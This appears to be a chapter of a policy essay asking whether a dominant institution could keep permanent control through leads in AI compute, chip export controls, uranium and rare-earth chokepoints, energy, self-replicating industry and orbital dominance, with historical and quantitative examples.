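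Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with an unspecified "Capability X", which the largest investor reaches first. Some time later a middling company can reproduce it, and eventually an individual can too, but by then the largest investor has moved on to something better. Actual training costs have fallen in this way. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

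They also give reasons why the leader's advantage may be larger than the simple model implies. The biggest investors have increased their spending much faster than anyone else. They also increasingly keep their methods secret, so methods now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs. OpenAI, for example, published details of GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. The finding that small users gain less from new algorithms also suggests a larger advantage for the leader.

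Whether a relative lead is enough for a singleton depends on what the rival is trying to do. A rival that wants to match the singleton has to close the gap, but one that wants to destroy it may only need to reach some fixed level of destructive ability, however far the singleton is above that level. Pilz and colleagues hope that leaders could use their better models for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but they doubt that this would work everywhere. A better protein-prediction model may still fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one helped to design. Such models can also take little computation to train. The protein predictor AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took.

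The performance effect can also run out. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and more compute has hardly made them more useful since. Where a task has such a ceiling, the leader stops improving near it and everyone else catches up. If AI for designing weapons had such a ceiling, a singleton's models would eventually lose their lead in quality, and it would have to rely on running more copies than its rivals. A slight advantage is enough for some purposes, since the slightly better side can win most direct contests, but it is less reassuring for an agency that must not lose even once.

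### The controls on China

American controls on chip exports to China are the closest thing to a test. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts that the United States restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022 and a year later extended the rules to chips designed to fall just under the first limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing requirement, which the Trump administration abandoned in May, days before it was due to take effect.

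Policy then loosened further. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, from January 2026 the government considered licences case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips such as Nvidia's H200, an advanced model but not the best. A condition in the Federal Register limited shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold to customers in the United States. Officials approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though these were not necessarily all delivered.

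On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This gap is between each country's best models. It is easy to confuse with the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, because most leading Chinese developers release their models openly. But the open-weight lag depends on what companies choose to publish as well as what they can build, so it is a poor measure of how far behind a country is.

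Both of Pilz and colleagues' effects are visible here. The American lead has survived for over three years, and no American capability has stayed out of Chinese reach for long. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* finds the small size of the gap surprising, given that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power. (The ratio depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's shares of new compute since 2022 imply about seven to one.)

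The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the compute used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the leader's effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. A follower with the same algorithms and one sixteenth of the leader's compute is then only about a year behind, because the leader had about a fifteenth of its current effective compute a year earlier. In general, the lag in years is ln R / ln G, where R is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's and G is the yearly growth factor of the leader's effective compute.

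The lag grows only with the logarithm of the compute ratio, which weakens the case for relying on an embargo. Cutting the follower's compute by another 90 per cent would add only about ten months. If the leader stopped buying more chips and only algorithms improved, the same cut would add about two years, but a ten-year lag would still require the leader to have about 59,000 times the follower's compute. The formula assumes that the follower learns every new method at once, so a secretive leader could extend the lag. Still, an embargo that reduces a rival's supply without nearly eliminating it seems to delay the rival by months or a few years.

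The actual lag is shorter than the formula predicts. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers recover roughly half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That would leave a lead close to the actual gap. Heffernan's summary is second-hand, but the 13 months fit the arithmetic above. In September 2026, Anthropic, an American AI company, said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin) reports that Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

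If the estimate is even roughly right, selling access to a model gives rivals part of the advantage that the chip embargo protects. A singleton could keep outsiders from using its best systems, but then it would have less to offer the societies beneath it.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls hinder AI development without blocking it outright, and that they affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run. The Institute for Progress, as cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, puts the computing power China has access to in 2026 at the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s. The 10^26-operation run in the earlier example would use less than 0.2 per cent of that capacity for a year. Controls that leave this much computing power available can't stop a determined government from training one powerful model, though they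 may well stop it from running as many copies as its rival.

### How the chips got through

China obtained much of its compute despite the controls. For 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated that smuggling supplied about 22 per cent of it and renting chips in other countries about 24 per cent, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all Chinese compute. Indictments and press investigations directly document a total close to the lower figure. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Kondi traces other chips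 to purchases by Chinese universities.

In 2025 the United States had only eight export-control officers stationed around the world. One of them visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to verify a company's servers and was shown dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines, according to an indictment described in Mint. The company had allegedly sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. More officers would presumably catch more evasion, and the government planned to have 20 by the end of 2026.

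Renting chips abroad was simpler because it was legal. A company in China could train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing them. A new rule closed most of this route in November 2026. It requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, and it extends general licensing to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

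Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H100s, which could perform roughly 10^25 operations in a year. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about two years, putting it within reach of a cluster below the threshold. The government can lower the threshold as methods improve, but doing so would cover more ordinary businesses and require more inspection.

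The first signs are that the rule has had an effect. Lin cites reports that the developer Zhipu may have to delay its next flagship model into 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it loses all its overseas computing. People close to the companies made both forecasts within weeks of the change.

### Whether China can replace them

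Smuggled and rented chips matter less if the target can make its own. So far China's production is far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even on generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

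Huawei's output can grow every year while its share falls, because Nvidia is growing so fast. The share matters for the relative lead, but whether Huawei can clear a fixed barrier depends on its absolute output, which is rising.

Huawei is also taking the substitute route from the earlier table, replacing advanced chips with many weaker ones. It links these chips with optical connections, as Tom's Hardware describes. The startup DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to sources cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If V5 succeeds, domestic chips will have proved adequate for frontier training, even though China is at least ten years behind in making the most advanced chips.

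The size of the American advantage in compute by 2030 depends heavily on China's effort to make its own chips. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds model two policies. If Washington deals with China commercially, the advantage peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and falls to fivefold or threefold by 2030. If Washington enforces strict controls on smuggling, renting and H200 sales, the advantage reaches twelvefold in 2027. It then rises to 17-fold by 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but drops to fivefold if production grows quickly. So even the strictest policy they consider could leave the United States with no larger an advantage in 2030 than the commercial policy might.

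The full range for 2030, a compute advantage of threefold to 17-fold, corresponds under the lag formula to a lead of five to 13 months at the present pace of progress. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, claims that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Twelve months is plausible, but 24 would require a compute advantage of about 225-fold or some other handicap on Chinese developers, such as secret methods they could not reproduce.

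### If the embargo were total

A singleton would have advantages that the United States lacked. The American controls left renting chips legal for four years, and the government also licensed sales. Officials had to consider Nvidia's revenue, the wishes of allies and the risk of Chinese retaliation. Their target was one of the two largest economies, with its own chip industry and a government determined to expand it. We therefore can't infer from this history how well an agency with uncontested dominance could enforce an embargo. We don't even know exactly what the partial American embargo achieved, since nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would have been without it.

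Such an agency could shut down every chip factory it didn't own. It could also build controls into the chips it sold. Sastry and colleagues discuss a registry of chips, physical limits on connecting them into large clusters, and hardware that an authority could disable remotely, although they note that some of these ideas still need fundamental research. According to Reuters, Nvidia already has software that can indicate which country a chip is in. The company has opposed a law that would require location checks, but a singleton wouldn't need Nvidia's agreement to impose them.

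A complete halt in supply would still leave outsiders with the chips already sold. Even if half of the remaining chips wore out every three years, a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would more than double outsiders' effective compute each year. The barrier would be permanent only if algorithms stopped improving, or if comparable AI required, whatever the method, a minimum amount of compute that outsiders could never assemble. Such a minimum may exist, but it could be very low for human-level thought, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

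Outsiders with few chips could run few experiments, which would probably slow their discoveries. But Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind most of the measured gains of the past decade, used no more data or compute than had been available before. A small group with modest equipment might find the next such design, and a singleton that controls only chips could not prevent it.

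## Can control of energy, raw materials and factories do it?

A rival that got around a chip embargo would still need fuel, metal and factories to power its computers and build weapons. A singleton might therefore control one of those instead of computing. Whether this would work depends on how concentrated the resource is, how visible its production and use are, and how fast a rival can replace it. In 1944, uranium looked as promising for this purpose as almost any resource ever has.

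### The uranium monopoly

Every early route to an atomic bomb began with uranium. Engineers could separate its rare isotope uranium-235, or turn part of the natural uranium into plutonium in a reactor. Thorium was a possible substitute, since a reactor can turn it into another uranium isotope that works in a bomb. According to the Historical Association, by the end of 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, controlled two of the three known sources of uranium, in the Belgian Congo and Canada. Germany held the third, at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia.

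In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to buy as much of the world's remaining uranium and thorium as possible. According to the Nuclear Museum, the bomb programme moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account to hide the purchases from Congress. In 1945 the Trust persuaded Belgium to grant it exclusive rights to ore from the Congo, which had supplied 68 per cent of the material acquired by the American programme by the start of 1947, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*.

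In a secret letter in December 1945, Groves estimated how much the Trust's group of nations controlled (Groves, 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*).

| Resource | Share the Trust's group controlled | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing | 97% | Not specified |
| Large, poorer uranium deposits that could soon be profitable | 60% | Sweden |
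| Large, low-grade uranium deposits, ignoring cost | 35% | Russia and Argentina |
| Thorium | About 65% | Not specified |

The 97 per cent covers only mines that were already working, so the monopoly was less complete than it looks. Groves dismissed Russia's ore as far inferior and probably unusable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". A government that badly wanted a bomb might well disregard them, and on that assumption, by his own figures, the Trust's group had only about a third of the large low-grade deposits. He also thought that the practicable minimum stock for a bomb project was 100 tons of uranium and thorium, so little that it would be hard to keep from a country the size of the Soviet Union. He told his superiors that controlling all the world's ore was impossible.

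Groves nevertheless expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years to build a bomb. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, explains that this estimate depended mainly on the weakness of Soviet industry. In the spring and summer of 1945, Groves had asked the companies behind the American bomb how long the Soviets would take to copy their plants. An official of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford, said the Soviets would not live long enough to build one. DuPont had needed help from at least 10,000 other companies to finish Hanford on time, and its president guessed that the Soviets would take at least four or five years even if they already had the basic plans. The vice-president of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a plant that separated uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion.

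The Central Intelligence Agency expected a shorter wait, but it trusted the ore monopoly too much. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 the agency expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and it repeated that date in a report of 24 August 1949. Five days later, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The bomb used plutonium, the route that DuPont's president had estimated would take four or five years.

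### Where the Soviet ore came from

Some of the Soviet Union's uranium came from the Congo. Germany had taken Congolese ore after it occupied Belgium in 1940, and in 1945 Soviet physicists found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide made from it. The Trust's exclusive rights could not prevent this, because the ore had left the mine years before. Ichikawa (2021), in *The Uranium Resource Development in the Soviet Union in Its Early Days*, uses Russian documents to trace this and the other sources of Soviet uranium.

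Much of the rest came from Eastern Europe. The Red Army occupied Jáchymov in 1945, and the Soviet Union agreed with the region's new governments to take their uranium. In 1946 it obtained uranium equivalent to 100.8 tonnes of metal, 62 tonnes of it from abroad. The mines that later belonged to Wismut, the Soviet company in East Germany, had about 300 miners in 1945, but East German uranium mines eventually employed as many as 40,000 people.

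Soviet uranium ore was very poor. In 1946 the average ore from Central Asia contained 0.07 per cent uranium, and the plants lost almost half of that in processing. The main mining enterprise there dug up 18,000 tonnes of ore that year to get seven tonnes of uranium. The government disregarded the costs of production. It sent out 245 prospecting parties, put prisoners to work, and expanded the enterprise to more than 21,000 people by October 1949. Miners inhaled dangerous amounts of radioactive gas and dust. Mining was a small part of the cost of a bomb in any case, so even very expensive ore could not make one unaffordable.

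American analysts had good evidence of the Soviet bomb project. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity was useful for extracting uranium metal, and by Steury's account only nuclear work could explain so much of it. Analysts calculated that the shipments might be enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 they noted that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they rejected the idea because known Soviet uranium reserves could not support a project of that size. In their worst case, the Soviets would have a bomb in January 1950, four months after the actual test.

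The Trust's monopoly did its owners some harm, because their belief in it led them to discount signs that somebody had got around it. A singleton that relied on a chokepoint could make the same mistake, and might be more prone to it, because its analysts would have seen the chokepoint work for much longer.

The ore shortage probably did delay the Soviet bomb. At the end of 1946, Soviet mines could not supply even half of what the first experimental reactor needed. But nobody knows how much of the total four-year delay was due to the Trust, since the Soviets benefited from espionage, German specialists and the knowledge that a bomb was possible.

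Uranium had also seemed scarce because few people had looked for it. In the 1950s Soviet geologists began to search with radiation detectors on trains, aircraft and helicopters, and found large deposits in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. By 1970 the Soviet Union was producing 17,500 tonnes a year and was the world's largest supplier. When a material has only just become valuable, its known reserves are a poor guide to how much of it a rival could find.

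### Owning the mines without governing the world

The Trust could buy mines in the Congo, but it had no access to mines in Tajikistan. An American government committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants to design an institution that would have access to both. David Lilienthal chaired the board, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of its technical reasoning. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Nations could keep activities that the board considered safe, such as small research reactors and the medical use of isotopes.

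The Authority would not have taxed anyone or run courts. It is probably the closest a major government has come to proposing worldwide control of an input as a substitute for world government.

The board had considered letting nations run their own mines and plants if they promised not to make bombs and accepted inspections. It thought this would fail because a plant that makes reactor fuel can be very similar to one that makes bomb material, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. They would not have to judge this if only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, because any other mine would be a violation whatever its purpose. They would still have to search the whole world for mines.

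The board also proposed spreading the Authority's plants among many countries. A state could seize those on its own soil, but the seizure would be obvious, and other states would have plants of their own and some time to respond. So even this very ambitious plan was designed to delay cheating and give warning of it, not to make it impossible.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations. It added swift punishment for violators, which no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only in stages, as the system of control came into operation. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused to give up the veto and proposed that states first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and then work out controls. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach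 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

The order of the steps was an obstacle because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its ore and stop its project while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. The plan would also have let foreign surveyors and managers into a country that depended on secrecy, and left punishment to a majority that usually sided with Washington. The American side expected a long monopoly, so it felt less pressure to offer better terms. Historians disagree about whether a more generous plan could have succeeded. I doubt it, since Stalin had already made the bomb a top priority.

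A singleton would not need a rival's consent, so the plan's failure is little evidence about whether a singleton could operate such a system. It is more relevant to how limited the system could be, because even an authority that owned only uranium mines and atomic plants would still have needed to enter any territory and overrule the most powerful states, and both superpowers treated that as a question of sovereignty.

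### Rare earths and the time it takes to replace a supplier

Rare earths are 17 metals used, among other things, to make strong magnets for electric motors and missile guidance systems. They are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but refining them is difficult and dirty, and most of the industry moved to China. In 2010 China mined about 97 per cent of the world's supply and cut its export quota by about 40 per cent. That September, after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near islands that both countries claim, shipments to Japan stopped for about two months, though Beijing denied ordering an embargo.

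Prices of several rare earths rose tenfold or more by the middle of 2011, and then fell steeply. Buyers had drawn on stocks, redesigned magnets to use less of the scarcest metals, and bought smuggled material. An American company restarted the Mountain Pass mine in California, and Japan helped finance an Australian mine with a refinery in Malaysia. China lost a case at the World Trade Organization in 2014 and dropped its export quotas the next year. In a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, the political scientist Eugene Gholz concluded that China's apparent power had faded quickly because markets adapted.

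That conclusion now looks premature. Cheap Chinese supply returned after the crisis and hurt the new producers, and the owner of Mountain Pass went bankrupt in 2015. Fourteen years after the crisis, the world had new mines but very little new refining. China's share of mining for magnet rare earths had fallen to 60 per cent by 2024, but it still refined 91 per cent of them and made an even higher share of permanent magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

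China used this position again in 2025. In April it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, and in October it announced much broader rules. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* describes these as requiring even a foreign company in a third country to get Beijing's permission to export goods containing more than 0.1 per cent of the controlled Chinese materials. Within weeks China and the United States made a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States reportedly delayed a rule that would have extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

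In November 2026 China extended that suspension only until 10 January 2027. It also extended to 27 January its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes an analyst who points out that general licensing and a prohibition on exports to American military users remain in place. China can therefore slow supplies again at short notice.

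Gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics, shows how long it can take to replace a supplier even when the need is obvious. China restricted exports in August 2023, and prices rose sharply. Yet China still supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024. In late 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* reported that Western projects were probably years from meaningful output. Pauses in the controls let buyers build stockpiles, but they also make it harder for a company to justify an expensive new refinery.

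An agency that wants to keep a chokepoint might therefore do better to sell the product cheaply most of the time than to withhold it. Low prices discourage competitors that need to make a profit, but they would not have discouraged Stalin, and Western governments have begun to pay for unprofitable refining. The rare-earth cases show that a supplier can keep a commercial lead for well over a decade, but they are weaker evidence of how long it could hold back a government that treated the matter as an emergency.

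### Why using a chokepoint wears it out

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, traces this kind of power to control over the hubs of global networks. Networks for payments, data and goods tend to concentrate on a few hubs because it is efficient to use the hub that everyone else uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can learn a great deal from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system connects most of the world's banks, disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union.

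Both powers depend on other countries continuing to use the hub. Those countries joined because it was cheap and seemed neutral, and each use of the chokepoint shows them what they risk by staying. Russia began building its own bank messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians talked about cutting it off from SWIFT. China's effort to make its own chips became more urgent as American controls tightened. Countries that have not yet been threatened also have a reason to look for alternatives.

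A hub's owner also loses information when it cuts a country off. A supplier that sells gallium under licence can ask who wants it and why, but once it stops selling, it has to find out by other means what the former buyers are doing. This is a further reason for a singleton to supply its subordinates and watch what they order.

Farrell and Newman describe a world in which no state can forbid another to build an alternative. A singleton could forbid it, and might need only occasional satellite photographs to enforce a ban on rare earth refineries, because separating rare earths at industrial scale takes large plants and produces a lot of waste. But the incentive to evade the ban would remain for as long as it was in force.

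### Energy

Energy is hard to use as a chokepoint because it comes from many sources, even though no rival can do without it. A singleton that controlled oil would also need to block or limit rivals' use of coal, gas, uranium, rivers, wind and sunlight.

Fuel and equipment also differ in how quickly a cut-off hurts. A country that loses its oil supply is in trouble when its stocks run out. In 1941 the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, effectively stopped selling it. Japan had perhaps two years' worth in storage, and within months it went to war to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. A singleton with overwhelming force might not fear such a response, but a leader with a narrower advantage should. By contrast, if China, which makes most of the world's solar panels, stopped exporting them, those already installed would keep working for 25 years or more.

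How visible a rival's energy use would be depends on what it was trying to do. Suppose it wanted to match all of today's industry. The world now uses electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 terawatts. A solar panel in a sunny place produces about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so the rival would need some 88,000 square kilometres of panels, an area slightly larger than Austria. Any other source on that scale would be just as hard to hide, because large power stations give off a lot of heat and need cooling, fuel deliveries and transmission lines.

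A rival that only wanted to train one powerful AI model would need far less. The training run of 10^26 operations discussed earlier would take about 7,900 H100s for a year. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 11 megawatts. Solar panels on about 11,000 ordinary roofs could supply that, with batteries for the night. A country of 50 million people that used as much electricity per head as the United States would consume around 70 gigawatts, and the run would take less than 0.02 per cent of that. A singleton could not stop the run by limiting total energy without causing severe hardship, so it would have to check where the power went.

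Energy limits are therefore much better suited to stopping a rival from matching the singleton than to stopping an attack that needs little power. But electricity that could run arms factories can also heat homes and desalinate water, so a permanent limit on energy would limit prosperity. A fixed limit would also fail if rivals could collect solar energy in space.

### Factories that can copy themselves

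Factories have been hard to replace partly because each depends on thousands of others, as DuPont's president told Groves. Workers with the right skills are also scarce and can't be manufactured, though AI might remove that constraint.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, started from American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, then added the cost of robots and computers to replace workers. He calculated that if the economy reinvested everything it produced, output would double roughly every year, even with 2017 production methods and no new technology. If it reinvested only half, doubling would take 20 months.

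Raw materials hardly affect the growth rate. Binder's central case in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* has a growth rate of 0.788 a year, which means doubling in about ten and a half months. Having to mine worse ores of the main metals over the first several doublings would lower the rate by about 0.02, adding roughly a week to each doubling. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so an economy can tolerate a very large rise in its cost. Poor ore did not stop the Soviet bomb for the same reason. Energy matters more, because without fossil fuels, and at today's costs, doubling would take closer to two years than one.

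Forethought's researchers estimate similar or faster growth. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimates that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AGI, and thinks it plausible that the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and William MacAskill discuss three phases, in which AI would first direct human workers, then robots would build more robots without human help, and finally machines would assemble products with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for doubling every week.

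These figures describe what might be physically possible under full automation. Someone who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Present growth is slower. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average.

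The danger for a singleton is that somebody might smuggle out a small set of machines and rebuild an industry from it. If the set doubles in size every T years and starts at a fraction s of the size of the singleton's industry, it catches up after T × log₂(1/s) years, assuming the singleton's industry stays the same size and nobody intervenes.

| Starting size, relative to the singleton's industry | Doubling every two years | Every year | Every week |
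|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 20 years | 10 years | 10 weeks |
| One millionth | 40 years | 20 years | 20 weeks |
| One billionth | 60 years | 30 years | 30 weeks |

The starting size matters little. A set of machines a million times smaller needs only 20 more doublings, so a singleton that lets out one machine in a billion is not much safer than one that lets out one in a thousand. The doubling time determines how long the singleton has to respond. If it notices the escaped industry at 1 per cent of its own size, it has over six years to act when doubling takes a year, but less than seven weeks when doubling takes a week.

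If the singleton's industry grows just as fast, the escaped industry never catches up while both keep growing. But the escaped industry could still become large enough to build dangerous weapons.

All this assumes that a small set of machines can copy itself completely, which Binder's calculation does not show. His self-copying unit is an economy with hundreds of industries, which nobody could smuggle out. A smaller set would probably need some parts from outside, and each of these would be a chokepoint. Advanced chips are obvious candidates, as are high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of reducers currently caps production of humanoid robots at around 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output, but expects the cap to rise as suppliers respond. A robot that can work with simpler gears, or a workshop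 that can make high-precision ones, would remove this chokepoint. A singleton's ability to control industry depends heavily on the size of the smallest set of machines that can make all its own parts, which may be as large as a city or as small as a shipping container.

### Whose soil the factories stand on

A leader in AI may not have the factories in its territory. If the United States developed AGI first, Davidson argues, it would have abundant thinking power, but most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials would be elsewhere. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to the people who owned those things. An American AI might guide workers in an existing German factory to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. Davidson tentatively expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, and each generation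 of machines to be about as widely spread as the one before.

The American government could forbid such sales, at great cost to its companies and at the risk of losing customers to Chinese ones. Binder notes that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, which makes the competitive problem worse, because if one country bans the robots, another can grow rich by allowing them. A single owner of all advanced AI would have no competitors to worry about, but it would still give up most of the world's existing industrial capacity while it built its own.

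Davidson doubts that a leading country could stop others from obtaining a few robots or chips and taking them apart to learn how they work. He suggests that it might keep control of industry abroad if its companies gradually bought the foreign factories, or if they instructed their AI systems not to help anyone copy the technology. Ownership is a weak protection if the host government decides to seize the plants. The designers of the Atomic Development Authority recognised this when they spread its plants among many countries.

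The AI systems might provide stronger protection by refusing to work for anyone who seized a factory. A government that took over a factory run by the singleton's AI could not operate it without AI of its own that could run the machines. That AI would need to be good enough to keep the factory going and build another, but it would not have to match the singleton's best.

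## Would control of space close the last route for rivals?

Smuggled self-copying machines would be most dangerous where the singleton could not find or reach them, and space has many such places. Finnveden and colleagues therefore counted departure into space among the three things a dominant institution would have to prevent. Other writers make stronger claims about space, and each could be true even if the others are false. Some hold that whoever controls orbit controls the Earth below, and others that whoever takes the solar system's resources will dwarf everyone who stays behind. A few have asked whether one actor could leave Earth and then stop anyone else from following.

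### Orbit as high ground

Everett Dolman, a political scientist who taught strategy to American air force officers, made the military case for controlling space in *Astropolitik* (2002). He adapted the geographer Halford Mackinder's 1919 argument that control of Eastern Europe would lead to control of the world. Dolman argued that whoever controls low Earth orbit controls the space around the Earth, and whoever controls that space dominates the planet. Low orbit extends to an altitude of about 2,000 kilometres. Most routes from Earth to anywhere else in space pass through it, and a rocket bound for the Moon burns most of its fuel reaching it.

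Dolman recommended that the United States leave the Outer Space Treaty, put weapons in low orbit before anyone else could, and use them to keep other states' weapons out. Other countries could still use space for trade. His plan is close to a policing singleton, since the United States would dominate the world by enforcing one ban, without having to govern anyone.

The plan has some basis in physics. A rocket heading to orbit burns for eight or nine minutes, gives off heat that satellites can detect, and can hardly dodge. Anything in low orbit moves at nearly eight kilometres a second, so a kilogram of metal there has about seven times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. *Freedom in outer space at risk*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, compares armed satellites to the fleets that dominant naval powers once used to control trade routes, and warns that a few states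 could use such satellites to deny others access to space.

But a satellite in low orbit can't wait over a launch site the way a fleet can wait outside a harbour, because it passes over in minutes. Suppose an orbiting interceptor can hit targets within 800 kilometres, the distance it flies in 200 seconds at four kilometres a second. It can then cover about 2 million of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, so keeping one interceptor within range of every place takes about 250. Stopping ten missiles fired together from one region takes about 2,500. That is expensive but no longer far-fetched, since operators already run more than 11,000 active satellites.

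A worse problem for Dolman is that satellites are easy to attack from the ground. A missile can destroy one without entering orbit, by climbing to the satellite's height and getting in its way. Climbing straight up to 1,000 kilometres takes about a quarter of the energy of orbiting there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* gives the rule of thumb that a missile can usually lift its payload to a height of about half its maximum range. It adds that hitting a satellite can be easier than hitting a missile, so a state with missile defences already has much of what it needs for an anti-satellite weapon, although it must also track its target precisely.

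Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, considers military control of orbit a serious possibility and dreads it. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he counts long-range ballistic missiles as space weapons, because they travel mostly through space, and argues that the main effect of going into space so far has been to make nuclear war more dangerous. A state that dominated orbit might become a world government that nobody on the ground could hold to account. Deudney favours arms control in orbit and wants humanity to give up large-scale colonisation.

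Dolman and Deudney disagree mostly about whether anyone should want orbital supremacy. How secure it would be depends on whether other states still have missiles. A singleton that had already disarmed every other state could hold orbit easily, but one that relied on orbit to disarm them would first have to survive their missiles. Either way, it would need to know who was building missiles on the ground.

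### The sunlight that misses Earth

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a society that captured a millionth of the Sun's output would have some 2,200 times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches our planet. Davidson builds on this in what he calls the Grabbing New Resources Argument. A country could outgrow the rest of the world by taking resources nobody owns, such as patents, the high seas and above all the Sun's energy. If it took nearly all of the solar system's resources, it would be in a strong position to take whatever lay beyond the solar system.

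The argument can support either of two conclusions, and the easier one to establish is that a country could use space to make an existing lead permanent. Davidson imagines that the United States has reached 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far ahead. If it stayed on Earth, it would eventually run out of things to invent, and other countries would catch up. But if each country claimed space resources only in proportion to its output, the United States would own 90 per cent of the solar system, and other countries could not change that by copying its technology.

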